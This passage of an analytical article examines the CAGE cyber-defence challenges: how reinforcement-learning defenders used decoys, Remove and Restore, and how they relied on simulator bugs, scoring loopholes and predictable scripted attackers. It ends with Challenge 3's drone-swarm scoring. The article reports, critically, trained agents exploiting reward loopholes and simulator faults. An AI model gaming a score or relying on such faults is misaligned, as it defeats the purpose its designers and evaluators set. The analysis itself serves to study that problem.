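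The second-placed agent's total loss rose from 57.14 points to 172.3, and its loss against Meander over 100 steps rose from 19.45 to 45.1. A simple defender that used only Restore scored within a few percent of its previous result. The team thinks the learned decoys had probably stopped working. The swap would also have disrupted anything else the agents had learned about those two servers, so decoys may not explain the whole decline. Still, the result fits the view that these agents used decoys mainly because they were effective.

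(Hammar and colleagues found a larger collapse when they rearranged the user and enterprise subnets before every game. The winning agent lost an average of 429 points against B-line over 100 steps, compared with about 14 on the original network. That test changed much more than the decoys, so it says less about their contribution.)

The lack of a penalty probably matters more for wasteful actions. All six of the Apple team's agents restored a healthy machine less than once per 100-step game on average, and the team suspects that the penalty for restoring taught them to be careful. But the two ensembles took between four and five actions per game on hosts that the attacker couldn't reach, and another agent took eleven. These figures include every type of action, but they show how agents can waste steps when they lose only time.

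A small penalty probably would not have stopped defenders from using decoys. At 0.05 points per decoy, 20 decoys would have carried the same penalty as one Restore. A decoy that prevented a single privileged exploit on a server would still have saved the defender at least 2 points, 40 times its own penalty.

But such a penalty could have changed the competition's results. An agent that placed ten more decoys per game than another would have lost an additional 4.5 points over the nine averages in the official score, more than the 2.89 points that separated first place from fifth.

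## Remove and Restore in Challenge 2

Claypoole and colleagues found that Remove made up about 56% of the actions of the Cardiff University agent that won Challenge 2. Excluding games against the Sleep attacker, only 0.26% of the agent's actions were Removes on a host where the attacker had user-level access, the condition under which Remove can work. At that rate, the agent used a Remove that could have achieved anything about once every four 100-step games.

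These figures cast doubt on the organisers' account of how the agent won. Kiely and colleagues say the agent analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it could escalate. They based this on charts of how often each agent chose each type of action, but acknowledge that such charts can't capture specific behaviours. For example, a Remove that expels an intruder is counted the same as a Remove on a healthy machine.

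### Why useless Removes survive training

In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) built a mathematical model of the game from its documentation, its source code and their own experiments. In their model, a Remove on a healthy host has no more effect than Sleep.

When the agent has placed its useful decoys and sees no alerts, Sleep, Monitor and a Remove on a healthy host all leave the network in the same state and earn the same reward. PPO makes an action more likely when it leads to a better total reward than the agent expected, and here none of the three does. Training therefore doesn't push the policy from one idle action to another, so one that it came to favor early by chance can persist.

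Remove even has a slight advantage over Sleep because some intrusions go unnoticed. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the defender sees most types of exploit only 95% of the time. If a host has a hidden foothold with probability q, and clearing it would save L points on average, using Remove there is worth qL points more than Sleep. The gain is small (0.002 points if q is 0.1% and L is 2) but never negative, so an agent that maximises the score should keep using Remove when it has nothing better to do.

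The wasted step matters only if the agent had a better use for it, such as placing another decoy. On a real network, repeated attempts to kill processes on healthy machines would probably interrupt somebody's work eventually.

### Where Remove can work

Remove can fail even before the attacker escalates. According to the Institute's guide, this happens if the exploited service runs as root (Linux) or SYSTEM (Windows), because the attacker takes over the service's account. Le and Stadler treat this as a separate state, in which the attacker still has to escalate to gain full control of the host, but only Restore can evict the attacker.

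The appendix of *CybORG++* and the model by Le and Stadler both list the services on each host. The table below shows the services that should give an attacker only a limited account, which Remove can clear.

| Host | According to *CybORG++* | According to Le and Stadler |
|---|---|---|
| User1 | SSH | FTP |
| User2 | Remote desktop | None |
| User3 and User4 | Apache | Apache |
| Enterprise0 | None | None |
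| Enterprise1 and Enterprise2 | SSH and Tomcat | Tomcat |
| Operational server and the three operational hosts | None | None |

The lists differ on User1, User2 and the SSH service on two enterprise servers. They all show that Remove can never work on Enterprise0 or any machine in the operational subnet. Restore is the only way to repair those five machines, one of which brings the largest penalty.

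### Restores on hosts with user-level access

Both defenders that Claypoole and colleagues studied used 65 to 70% of their Restores on hosts where the attacker had only user-level access, and both usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. Since so few of the Cardiff agent's Removes could have worked, the agent must have used Restore for most of the intrusions it cleared.

The Cardiff agent still used Restore far less often than Remove. It lost about 13.8 points per 100-step game against B-line, so it can't have used Restore more than about 14 times in an average game. The score doesn't show how much of the loss came from Restore. (For comparison, Rice and colleagues attribute 41.4% of one Challenge 4 defender's loss to the same 1-point charge.)

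Claypoole and colleagues conclude that Remove would have been just as effective on the hosts with user-level access. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "user-level". If they mean that the account the attacker gained had only user privileges, Remove could have cleared these hosts. If they mean every host on which the attacker had not yet escalated, Remove would have failed on some of them, because those hosts were running the exploited service as root. The first meaning seems more likely, because the same analysis separates exploits that give privileged access directly from those that don't.

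Even then, the defender could not easily tell which kind of host it was dealing with. The standard 52-bit observation uses the same bits for every detected exploit, whichever account the attacker has gained. The original simulator also reported every Remove as a success. The Institute corrected this fault in its own version, but the 52-bit observation shows only that the defender has used Remove on a host, so an agent that relies on it still needs to use a step on Analyse to learn whether the Remove worked.

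### Which side acts first

Remove also has to take effect before the attacker escalates. The sources differ on what happens when both sides act on the same host in the same step. Claypoole and colleagues write that the blue agent acts first. Le and Stadler agree, though they concede the order looks strange. The Alan Turing Institute's guide describes the actions as simultaneous and lists which action prevails, but elsewhere it tentatively describes the red agent as going first.

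The official software reference on the CAGE Challenge site doesn't give the order in which actions run in Challenges 1 and 2. According to the reference, actions in Challenges 3 and 4 are simultaneous in concept but run one after another in order of priority. A separate function handles the steps of the first two challenges.

The guide's own list can be used to test the two possible orders.

| Red action | Blue action | Prevails in the guide | Expected if blue acts first | Expected if red acts first |
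|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Remove | Escalate | Remove, on hosts where it can work | Escalate |
| Exploit | Decoy | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit |
| Exploit | Restore | Exploit | Exploit | Restore |
| Escalate | Restore | Restore | Restore | Restore |

The second row fits both orders because, in Le and Stadler's model, the attacker chooses which service to exploit from those it found in its last scan. A decoy that the defender adds after that scan cannot attract the exploit.

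If red acted first, a Restore later in the same step would wipe out its new foothold, but the guide lists the exploit as prevailing. If blue acts first, only the first row does not fit. The guide's rule for Remove may have come from hosts where the exploited service runs as root, since on those hosts Remove fails and the escalation succeeds whichever side goes first. The evidence therefore better supports blue acting first, which favours Claypoole and colleagues' view of Remove.

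### One server under both orders

Suppose the attacker has just exploited Enterprise1's Tomcat service, which runs under a limited account in both lists. The defender has seen the alert, and the attacker is about to escalate privileges.

| Order | If the defender uses Remove | If the defender uses Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Blue acts first | The attacker loses its foothold and can't escalate. Loss: 0 | The attacker loses its foothold and can't escalate. Loss: 1 |
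| Escalation prevails over Remove | The attacker gains full control, and the defender restores the server in the next step. Loss: 2 | Restore prevails over the escalation. Loss: 1 |

The 2 points lost in the bottom row are 1 for a step of privileged access and 1 for the later Restore. If the attacker had entered through a service that runs as SYSTEM, Remove would fail under both orders and the loss would again be 2.

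That assumes the defender realises immediately that Remove has failed. If it has to use Analyse first, the attacker keeps the server for another step and the loss rises to 3. If Remove works with probability s, trying it first has an expected loss of 3(1 − s), compared with a certain loss of 1 for Restore. Restore is better when s is below two thirds.

The defenders' actual Restores fall close to this threshold. Suppose that all of them were on servers, that Remove would have worked on every host with user-level access, and that the defender couldn't tell these hosts from the rest. Then s would be 65 to 70%, and trying Remove first would lose an average of 0.9 to 1.05 points, about the same as the 1 point lost by restoring immediately.

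This comparison does not account for what the attacker does with the extra steps. Even a small increase in the risk of Impact would make Restore the better choice.

The case for Restore is much stronger on the operational server, where both lists rule out Remove. A defender that uses Remove anyway loses 1 point when the attacker escalates. If it then uses Analyse while the attacker uses Impact, it loses another 11 points, and using Restore in the third step brings the total loss to 13. A defender that restores the server at the first alert loses only 1 point. According to the guide, the defender always sees exploits on this server, so it never has to wait for an alert.

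On a user machine, the formula favours trying Remove first. A failure followed by Analyse and Restore loses 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2 points, so Remove is worth trying if it works more than one time in six. This calculation again leaves out the risk that the attacker will move on to a server.

### When a Restore is excessive

An administrator who found an intruder using a limited account on a working server would probably not reset the whole machine first. They could kill the malicious process, check whether it was gone, and reset the machine only if needed. In CybORG, checking takes a full step, which is long enough for the attacker to escalate. Because of that delay and because every reset carries the same penalty, an immediate Restore can still be a sensible way to save points.

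A larger penalty for Restore would justify trying Remove first at lower values of s. If the penalty were c points, a failed Remove on a server would lose 2 + c points in total, including the step spent on Analyse, so trying Remove first would be better whenever s exceeded 2/(2 + c). That threshold is about 67% at the official penalty of 1 and about 29% at a penalty of 5.

Restore also has the drawback of deleting the host's decoys, but an agent that spends more than half its steps on useless Removes has plenty of time to replace them. Replacement takes a single step on Enterprise1, which accepts only one type of decoy. The main risk is that the attacker will return before the decoy is in place.

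Better information about the attacker might reduce the need for precautionary Restores. Le and Stadler trained a defender that keeps many guesses about the true state of the network. After each action, it tries that action on the guesses in a copy of the simulator and keeps those that would have produced what it observed. The guesses include the type of access the attacker has on each host, so the defender can estimate whether a Remove worked.

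Over 100 steps, this defender lost an average of 11.56 points against Meander, compared with 16.6 for the Cardiff agent, and 12.82 against B-line, compared with 13.76. The comparison favors the newer agent, which trained separately for each attacker, while Cardiff's competition entry had to work out which one it was facing. The guesses also cover decoys and the attacker's scans, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better between Remove and Restore.

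### Zero against the Sleep attacker

Almost all agents scored zero against the Sleep attacker, which they could have done even while using Remove constantly. But Claypoole and colleagues found that both agents they studied chose Sleep at nearly every step.

The organisers' baseline results show that an agent could fail this test. The table in *Beyond CAGE* gives each baseline's total loss and its six average losses against B-line and Meander. Subtracting those averages from the total gives the loss against the Sleep attacker.

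| Baseline defender | Loss against the Sleep attacker over the three game lengths |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Basic PPO agent | About 0.05 |
| Picks actions at random | 16.2 |
| Repairs only with Restore | 165.5 |

The random defender's figure confirms that the subtraction works. The three games total 180 steps, and 13 of the 145 possible actions are Restores, so a random defender should lose about 16.1 points to Restores.

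The defender that repaired only with Restore must have used it in about 92% of the steps against the Sleep attacker, which does nothing. It is unclear what triggered these Restores, since the defender was supposed to react to signs of an attack. Its result shows that testing against the Sleep attacker could reveal that a defender reset machines indiscriminately.

The official evaluation had no simulated users to raise false alarms; Claypoole and colleagues list such users among the additions in Challenge 4. Without them, a trained agent had a much easier task, since it only had to learn not to restore a host with no alerts.

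The evaluation therefore didn't test whether an agent would hold back after a false alarm. If users had triggered one false alarm every ten steps, an agent that answered every alarm with Restore would have lost about 18 points over the three game lengths, more than six times the gap between first and fifth place, while one that always used Remove would still have scored zero.

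## Simulator bugs and scripted attackers that defenders relied on

A defender can score well in CybORG for reasons that would not help it on a real network. Three of them are easy to confuse:

- **Coding fault:** the program does something its designers didn't intend. For example, the original simulator reported every Remove as a success.
- **Deliberate simplification:** the program works as intended, but the model differs from a real network. For example, every exploit against a decoy fails.
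- **Loophole in the scoring rule:** the program calculates the score correctly, but the rule lets a defender keep its points while behaving in a way the organisers wouldn't want. For example, an agent can spend half the game using Remove on healthy machines.

A programmer can fix a bug without changing the rules, but removing a simplification requires a more realistic model, and closing a loophole requires different penalties.

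It is not always clear whether a simulator behavior is a bug or a design choice. For example, the Remove action fails if the exploited service runs as root or SYSTEM, and the Alan Turing Institute's guide says only that this "may not be a bug". An agent can't learn the difference in training, because it learns from rewards and has no information about what the designers intended.

It is hard to show that an agent relied on a simulator fault, because the fault may simply make the game easier for every defender. The clearest test would be to run the trained policy, unchanged, on the repaired simulator and compare it with a policy trained there. If the old policy did much worse, it had depended on the fault.

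### Curiosity and the winner of Challenge 1

Bates and colleagues raise the possibility that agents exploited bugs in Challenge 1. They had added curiosity to a Challenge 2 defender and it didn't help, although it had helped Mindrake, the team that won Challenge 1. Curiosity is an extra reward that an agent generates for itself during training. The reward is larger when a separate model wrongly predicts the result of an action, so the agent keeps trying actions whose results the model can't yet predict.

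They suggest that later bug fixes may have made curiosity redundant, partly by ruling out "potentially unorthodox defense strategies" that used faults in Challenge 1. This is plausible, because faulty code produces surprising results and curiosity rewards surprise. But they don't name the faults or describe a strategy that used them, and they ran their experiments only in Challenge 2.

The Mindrake team explains the benefit differently. Foley, Highnam and colleagues report that curiosity nearly doubled the reward against B-line, which presumably means it nearly halved the loss. They say it helped the agent cope with a partly random attacker and with actions that sometimes fail. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *mindrake* page, which hosts the team's code, curiosity made up for sparse rewards and worked better than a denser reward the team had written by hand.

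In Challenge 2, Foley and colleagues again found that curiosity helped against B-line but not against Meander. They think a defender trained on B-line's near-identical attacks is more likely to overfit, while Meander's exploration already forces a defender to try many responses. None of these accounts mentions simulator bugs.

Foley and colleagues also checked whether their Challenge 2 agents were defending the network or pursuing some unintended goal. They hid parts of the agents' observations and measured the change in score. Without the bits that show the attacker's access, the agent trained against Meander lost an average of 781.23 points per game. Without the bits that show scans, it lost 44.70, about two and a half times its normal loss. The agents clearly responded to intrusions, but the test doesn't rule out that they also benefited from a simulator bug.

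One comparison is consistent with agents exploiting simulator bugs. Over 100 steps, Mindrake's Challenge 1 agent lost 8.09 points against B-line and 4.58 against Meander. When the team used the same design as a baseline in Challenge 2, it lost 18.49 points against B-line and 47.60 against Meander. But Challenge 2 also gave both sides more actions, so the decline may have nothing to do with bugs.

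The claim about Challenge 1 is therefore a guess, but its authors knew the agent well. Two of the three, Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis, also worked on both Mindrake papers.

### The patches after the Challenge 2 deadline

In August 2022, after the 18 July deadline for Challenge 2, the maintainers fixed two bugs. One had made an exploit fail on User3 and User4. The other had made the defender's first observation wrongly show that the attacker had scanned every host.

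Bates and colleagues then trained the winning Cardiff design again on the repaired code.

| Attacker | Steps | Average loss, competition code | Average loss, repaired code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | 3.47 | 4.23 | +22% |
| B-line | 50 | 6.41 | 7.60 | +19% |
| B-line | 100 | 13.76 | 15.99 | +16% |
| Meander | 30 | 5.64 | 5.62 | About 0 |
| Meander | 50 | 8.69 | 8.89 | +2% |
| Meander | 100 | 16.60 | 17.00 | +2% |

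They also trained the agent on the old competition code and reproduced the original scores, so a difference in their training set-up probably did not cause the higher losses. They attribute the losses to the repairs.

The faults probably made the game easier for every entrant, because a failing exploit slows the attacker whatever the defender does. The replication doesn't show that the winner took advantage of them. The retrained agent's higher losses show that the repaired game is harder for this design. Because retraining gave the agent a chance to adapt, those losses don't measure how badly the original policy would have done in the repaired game.

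The failing exploit probably accounts for most of the difference. B-line enters through one of four user machines, and the fault affected two of them. Meander works through all the user machines and can move to another if an exploit fails. The difference against B-line also grows with the length of the game, from 0.76 points over 30 steps to 2.23 over 100, which fits a fault that hindered the attacker each time it had to start again. The false scan signal appeared only at the start, so its effect was more likely a one-off. The published scores cover only the two repairs together, so they can't confirm this explanation.

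The false signal might still have helped agents a little. The standard observation has no step counter, so an agent could use a pattern that appears only at the start to recognize that the game has just begun, which is the best time to place decoys. No one has published a test of whether any agent did this.

The winner's total loss over the six combinations rises from 54.57 to 59.34 points on the repaired code. That is worse than the sixth-placed entry's 58.62, but the repairs would probably have changed the other entries' scores too, so the results don't show that the wrong team won.

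### Other faults in the Challenge 2 code

*CybORG++* lists more faults and says they probably influenced the strategies agents learned, but it doesn't test this on trained agents. Its score comparison uses simple scripted defenders to check that MiniCAGE behaves like the full simulator.

| Coding fault | Possible effect on a defender | Evidence that agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Only some types of exploit reliably trigger the host penalty | It can ignore some intrusions without losing points | None |
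| The program identifies the Vsftpd decoy as the Apache decoy | The decoy may be weaker than it should be | None |
| Nothing removes the Femitter decoy from a host | The decoy may survive a Restore | Indirect: some top agents favoured Femitter |
| Some exploits fail on hosts where they should work | The attacker wastes steps | Indirect: scores fell after the August patches |
| The defender misses more intrusions on certain hosts | It may learn to repair those hosts without an alert | None |

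The Vsftpd fault would matter most on User3 and User4, where several real services have ranks from 3 to 6 in the simulator's exploit ranking. Vsftpd has rank 7 and Apache has rank 3, so an attacker that treated the decoy as Apache would usually try a real service first. On the operational server, the only real exploit has rank 0.1, so either decoy would draw the attack.

The Femitter fault could help explain why successful agents tended to choose that decoy. If the decoy survived a Restore, it would keep protecting the server, and the defender would not need to spend a step replacing it.

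Femitter's popularity has simpler explanations, though, such as its high rank and the lack of any other decoy for Enterprise1 and Enterprise2. Agents would also need to place a permanent decoy only once, so the fault doesn't explain well why they placed Femitter many times. Training the same agent with and without the fault would help test the link, which is only a hypothesis for now.

The designers made most exploits visible 95% of the time, presumably as a simple imitation of imperfect monitoring, but a fault makes the detection rate much lower on certain hosts. An agent therefore has good reason to repair those hosts even when they look healthy. This could explain some of the Cardiff agent's many useless Removes, but so could the lack of a penalty for them.

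### Attackers that follow a script

There is much stronger evidence that defenders relied on the scripted attackers, which are a deliberate simplification, than that they relied on simulator bugs. Foley and colleagues write that they designed their defender, which has a specialist for each attacker and a controller that chooses between the specialists, "specifically to exploit" the fact that there were two adversaries.

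The controller needs only four steps to identify the attacker. The team recorded both attackers' opening moves and found that Meander scans two different hosts in that time, while B-line doesn't. A hand-written rule based on this difference identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test games. After four steps, the learned controller from Challenge 1 never recognised Meander and was right about B-line 76.8% of the time.

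The choice matters because each specialist does worse against the attacker it wasn't trained against. The team's two B-line specialists lost 12.95 and 14.43 points per 100-step game against B-line, but 269.64 and 145.26 against Meander. The specialist trained against Meander was more adaptable, losing 17.71 points against Meander and 24.91 against B-line.

The new controller chooses a specialist once per game. An attacker that opened like B-line and then explored the whole network might therefore face the wrong specialist until the end. Neither scripted attacker does this, so the competition couldn't reveal the weakness.

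*Beyond CAGE* describes another predictable feature of Meander. The agent keeps a list of the hosts it has exploited and doesn't exploit them again unless its latest attempt failed. This stops it from wasting steps on machines it already controls, but also means it generally won't retake a machine after the defender evicts it.

This makes repairs far more valuable than they would be against a persistent attacker. Suppose the defender restores a user machine in step 20 of a 100-step game. If the attacker never returns, the machine stays clean for 81 steps, and the Restore loses 1 point but prevents 8.1 points of penalties. If the attacker retakes the machine within two or three steps, the same Restore prevents only 0.2 or 0.3 points on that machine.

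### Tests on changed networks and a new attacker

*Beyond CAGE* tested Apple's six entries under new conditions without retraining them. One test swapped two enterprise servers, which made many of the learned decoys useless. Another swapped the identities of four user machines, along with their operating systems and the routes that led from them. A third kept every machine as it was but let all four user machines lead to both of the first two enterprise servers instead of only one each.

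The team also created RandomMeander, which can exploit a host even if it has already done so. The table gives each entry's total loss on the three networks and its loss over 100 steps against the old and new versions of Meander.

| Entry and its place in Challenge 2 | Original network | User machines swapped | Extra routes | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble (2nd) | 57.14 | 166.2 | 71.2 | 19.45 | 26.83 |
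| Ensemble (6th) | 58.62 | 147.2 | 74.1 | 19.81 | 26.34 |
| Transfer Learning (8th) | 69.91 | 131.9 | 87.6 | 18.24 | 24.68 |
| Transfer Learning with embedding (9th) | 72.26 | 166.2 | 103.5 | 24.31 | 26.95 |
| Tuned PPO (10th) | 73.44 | 95.2 | 74.3 | 22.82 | 37.54 |
| Hierarchical PPO (14th) | 120.15 | 176.9 | 117.4 | 57.89 | 42.08 |

Doing well in the competition did not guarantee doing well on a different network. Swapping the user machines nearly tripled the second-placed entry's loss, while the tenth-placed entry lost only about 30% more than before and became the best of the six.

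Most of the second-placed entry's extra loss came from B-line. Its loss over 100 steps rose from 11.5 to 54.5 points against B-line, but only from 19.45 to 27.6 against Meander. According to the team, the rise was smaller against Meander because it takes all the user machines before moving on, so it matters less which machine is which.

The extra routes did much less harm, and the team considers them the most realistic of its changes. A defender usually knows what is installed on its own machines but may not know every path between them. Meander's results barely changed because it attacks all the user machines. The added losses came from B-line, which now had more ways through the network.

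The results for RandomMeander are better evidence that agents relied on the attacker's script, because RandomMeander is less efficient than Meander. Against a defender that did nothing, Meander caused an average loss of 972.43 points and RandomMeander caused 794.00, but five of the six trained entries lost more against RandomMeander than against Meander.

Part of the increase may have a different cause. Retaking a machine helps only against a defender that evicts attackers, so RandomMeander could be a harder opponent for any competent defender, regardless of training. But the simple defender that repaired machines only with Restore also evicts attackers, and its loss fell from 192.62 to 175.22, which suggests that unfamiliarity contributed to the increase. The trained entries still did far better than that simple defender, so most of what they had learned remained useful.

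King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attribute defenders' trouble with changed networks to the usual format of their observations. Each position in a fixed list of bits always refers to the same host, so the policy learns how to respond to each position. Listing the same hosts in a different order can make such an agent perform no better than random.

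King and colleagues instead represent the network as a graph, with hosts as nodes and communication between them as edges. The policy applies the same calculation to every host, so it can handle hosts in a new order or a larger network without retraining. They report that their agents handled altered networks and new attackers better than earlier agents did.

### Changed attackers in Challenge 4

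Challenge 4 made it harder to memorise the network. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the simulator randomly gives each security zone one to six servers and three to ten user hosts, and each machine runs one to five services. But the official evaluation uses only one attacking program, FiniteStateRedAgent, over 100 games of 500 steps. This program chooses its next action at random, using fixed probabilities that depend on how far its attack on a host has progressed.

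Rice and colleagues changed those probabilities to make the attacker more likely to exploit hosts, escalate its privileges, and return to hosts it already controlled. The average loss of KEEP, the graph-based defender from King and colleagues, rose from 187.32 to 1,115.65 points, and that of H-MARL Expert, another leading defender, rose from 136.43 to 842.76. *Trident* (2026), a framework for generating attackers, produced one that raised the losses of the same two types of defender from about 202 to 2,084 and from about 133 to 850.

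These attackers are both unfamiliar and stronger than the official one, so the larger losses alone don't show that the defenders had overfitted to it. Rice and colleagues also trained KEEP further against their own attacker in three runs. The average improvement ranged from 25.5 to 109.3 points, at most about 12% of the loss the new attacker had added. Longer training might have recovered more, but this result suggests that the attacker's strength mattered more than its novelty.

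The same audit directly tested one way that defenders rely on the simulator's inner workings. Actions in Challenge 4 take several steps, and the simulator discards any new action sent to an agent that is still busy. The maintainers intended this simplification, but the simulator gives no error, and the documented observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both get that information from elsewhere in the simulator.

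When Rice and colleagues turned off that check without retraining the defenders, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per game and H-MARL Expert lost another 145.98. Nearly all of the added losses came from penalties for Restores that the simulator had discarded. Penalizing discarded Restores looks more like a fault, because the code describes the penalty as being for the host's downtime, and a discarded Restore causes no downtime.

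### The organisers' rule against exploitation

For Challenge 4, TTCP reserved the right to remove an agent from the leaderboard if its makers had violated the spirit of the challenge by "exploiting any mechanism" to gain an unfair advantage. Entrants who were unsure about a change could email the organisers, who would decide case by case.

The rule would most clearly cover a team that found a coding fault, kept quiet about it and built an agent around it. It is less clear what should happen if an agent learns to exploit a fault during training and its makers never notice, because the rule refers to what participants did.

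Defenses that rely on simplifications are also hard to judge. Mindrake's controller in Challenge 2 used a known difference between two published attackers, and the team described the method openly. The method would be of little use against a real intruder, but every other entrant could have used it, so the advantage is hard to call unfair.

The organisers set aside 20 February to 29 March 2024 for fixing problems that participants found. They promised not to change the code after that until the competition closed on 10 May, unless a change was absolutely necessary. This gave participants a stable simulator to train on, but a minor fault discovered in April would probably stay in the game until the end.

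## Challenge 3: scoring a drone network by its messages

Challenge 3 replaced the factory network with a swarm of 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground after a disaster. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis et al., 2023) describes the simulation. The drones move semi-randomly over a square of 100 by 100 units, and each can send messages directly only to drones within 30 units, so messages often pass through several drones. At every step, a simulated user at each drone sends one message to a randomly chosen drone. Every drone's firmware contains malware planted during manufacture. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the malware activates on a random drone, evicts the blue agent there and takes full control. It then switches at random between breaking into neighbouring drones, flooding drones with traffic, blocking messages and listening in. Each drone that the malware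 doesn't control has its own blue agent, which sees little beyond its immediate surroundings.

### What loses points

The score depends almost entirely on the users' messages.

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| A block stops a message | 1 |
| The malware intercepts a message | 1 |
| A drone drops a message because it has run out of bandwidth | 1 |
| No route to the recipient exists | 1 |
| The malware controls all 18 drones at step t | 18 × (500 − t) |

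A game lasts up to 500 steps, so the worst possible score is −9,000, which means that all 18 messages fail at every step. The organisers average each entry's score over 1,000 games. (Hicks and colleagues print the last penalty as −(18*(t−500)), which would award points because t is below 500. The stated minimum of −9,000 shows that they mean a loss.)

The penalty for losing the whole swarm treats every remaining message as lost. If the malware takes the last drone at step 100, the defenders lose 7,200 points at once. Without this penalty, the defenders would stop losing points when the game ended, so they could improve their score by letting the malware take the swarm as fast as possible.

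In Challenge 3, the defender loses no points for a compromised drone until the malware controls all of them. The malware can control 17 drones without affecting the score, as long as the messages get through and it doesn't read them. In Challenge 2, the defender lost a point for each step an attacker had full control of a server, even if the attacker did nothing there.

No blue action has a price either. Apart from Sleep, a blue agent can choose from four:

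- **RemoveOtherSessions** clears a low-privilege intruder from the agent's own drone and works 90% of the time.
- **RetakeControl** evicts the malware from another drone, even if the malware has full control, and works 75% of the time.
- **BlockTraffic** adds another drone to the agent's block list.
- **AllowTraffic** takes a drone off the list again.

RetakeControl is the nearest equivalent of Restore, which subtracted 1 point per use in the earlier challenges. Each drone has 100 units of bandwidth per step. A retake uses 10 of them on every drone along its route, and a user's message uses 1. Even a drone that relays all 18 messages therefore has room for eight retakes in the same step. A ninth would leave room for only ten messages, and the other eight could fail. The number of points a retake loses depends on how busy the network is, and is usually zero.

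When Hicks and colleagues switched the malware off, the swarm still lost an average of 355.3 points per game, about 4% of the maximum, because users sent messages to drones that were out of reach. The blue agents can't prevent these losses because they can't steer the drones.

### Blocking an infected drone

A block can stop an attack, but it can also stop messages from honest users. Suppose 14 drones form a well-connected group, and one of them, B, is the group's only link to an infected drone, X. Three healthy drones can reach the group only through X. X is flooding a drone in the group, which uses up all of that drone's bandwidth. B can end the flood by blocking X.

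If the block stops all direct traffic between B and X in both directions, it separates the 14 drones from the other four. Each user writes to one of 17 other drones at random, so an average of 2 × 14 × 4 / 17, or about 6.6, messages per step are sent between the two groups, and all of them fail.

| Drone that X is flooding | Points lost per step without a block | Points lost per step with the block |
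|---|---|---|
| A drone in the group that relays nothing for others | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 8.1 | 6.6 |

In the first row, the flood stops only the messages its target sends and receives, about one of each per step, so the block does more than three times as much damage as the attack. In the second row, the flood has already split the swarm in two and silenced B as well, so the block saves 1.5 points per step.

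The loss from blocking X depends on how many drones are connected to the rest only through X. If there were none, and the other 17 drones were all in the group, the block would lose only 2 points per step. The loss also depends on which messages the block stops. If it stopped only messages to or from X and let X relay messages for the other drones, B would lose about 1.6 points per step in the original layout, and blocking would be worthwhile in both rows.

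B could also try to retake X immediately, which takes an average of 1.33 attempts. Even if the flood continued during every attempt, B would lose about 2.7 points in the first case and 10.8 in the second. B would lose 13.2 by blocking X for two steps. But a flooded drone may not have the 10 units of bandwidth it needs for a retake. A block should work even then, because it changes only B's own list. It can also keep X from breaking into drones on the other side while B prepares a retake.

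If X were only listening in, the block would not change the score, because each message between the two sides would lose 1 point whether X overheard it or B stopped it. A military commander, however, might much prefer a lost message to one that the enemy has read, while a rescue worker might not care who was listening.

### Rules against learned defenders

Hand-written rules did far better than reinforcement learning in this challenge. Bates and colleagues report that the top solutions were heuristics and that nobody had yet published an efficient learned agent for it. Hicks and colleagues, who include members of the Mindrake team, wrote the set of rules that ranked first among 12 approaches from eight teams in the preliminary results of July 2023. (TTCP names the winners of the first two challenges on its overview page but no winner for the third.)

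They call their agent Canary. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Every drone that still has its blue agent broadcasts a short message with its own number, the "canary".
2. Each drone keeps track of which neighbours it has heard from. A drone that the malware has taken over stops broadcasting, so its silence gives it away.
3. A drone that notices a missing canary broadcasts the number of the silent drone, the "whistle". Other drones repeat the whistle across the swarm.
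4. A drone that knows of an infected drone tries to repair it. Usually it blocks the infected drone, then retakes it, then lifts the block. In 22.5% of cases it skips the block and retakes immediately.
5. A drone with nothing to repair uses RemoveOtherSessions on itself.

The simulator lets each drone broadcast 16 bits per step without using up its ordinary bandwidth. Canary needs only 11 of them: five for each of two drone numbers and one to mark a repeated whistle.

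The table shows the average loss over 1,000 games for Canary, the simple rules that came with the simulator, and several teams of learned agents.

| Defender | Points lost | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Always sleeps | 8,292.1 | 92% |
| Blocks drones that show signs of an attack, otherwise uses RemoveOtherSessions | 8,312.2 | 92% |
| Retakes drones at random | 8,309.7 | 92% |
| Retakes neighbours that show signs of an attack, otherwise uses RemoveOtherSessions | 8,087.4 | 90% |
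| Always uses RemoveOtherSessions | 7,396.8 | 82% |
| PPO, standard observation | 7,617.8 | 85% |
| PPO, agents also broadcast their chosen actions | 6,745.3 | 75% |
| Canary | 1,577.7 | 18% |
| 7 Canary drones and 11 learned ones | 1,487.9 | 17% |

The plain PPO agents did worse than a rule that repeats the same action forever, partly because the standard observation doesn't record which neighbours were broadcasting a step ago. An agent without memory therefore can't tell when a neighbour has stopped broadcasting. Hicks and colleagues gave the agents a new observation that included each drone's last action on every neighbour and a warning when a neighbour probably needed repair. The loss fell to 6,884.4 points, which closed only about 12% of the gap to Canary.

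This score is also hard to learn from because the penalty at each step depends on what the whole swarm does. An agent that removes an intruder at the right moment may still receive a large penalty because of a flood elsewhere. The plain PPO agents chose fairly evenly among the available actions, including Sleep, which suggests that they had learned little about which actions helped.

Hicks and colleagues also tried leaving the penalty for unreachable recipients out of training, since no agent could affect it. In their table, agents trained without the penalty lost slightly more points (6,884.4, compared with 6,770.5), although their scores varied less from game to game. They still list the change among their improvements, and the best mixed team used it.

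The mixed team is the strongest result for learning, but it doesn't show that learned agents can replace the rules. Hicks and colleagues first trained one learned drone among 17 Canary drones, then gradually raised the number of learned drones. They stopped at 14 because performance had begun to decline. The learned drones received their repair warnings from Canary's messages, so they didn't have to discover how to detect an infection. The team beat Canary alone by about 90 points, or 6%, which is nearly three times the standard error for tests of this size. However, Hicks and colleagues picked the best of many possible mixes, which biases the result upward.

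### Behaviours that the score favoured

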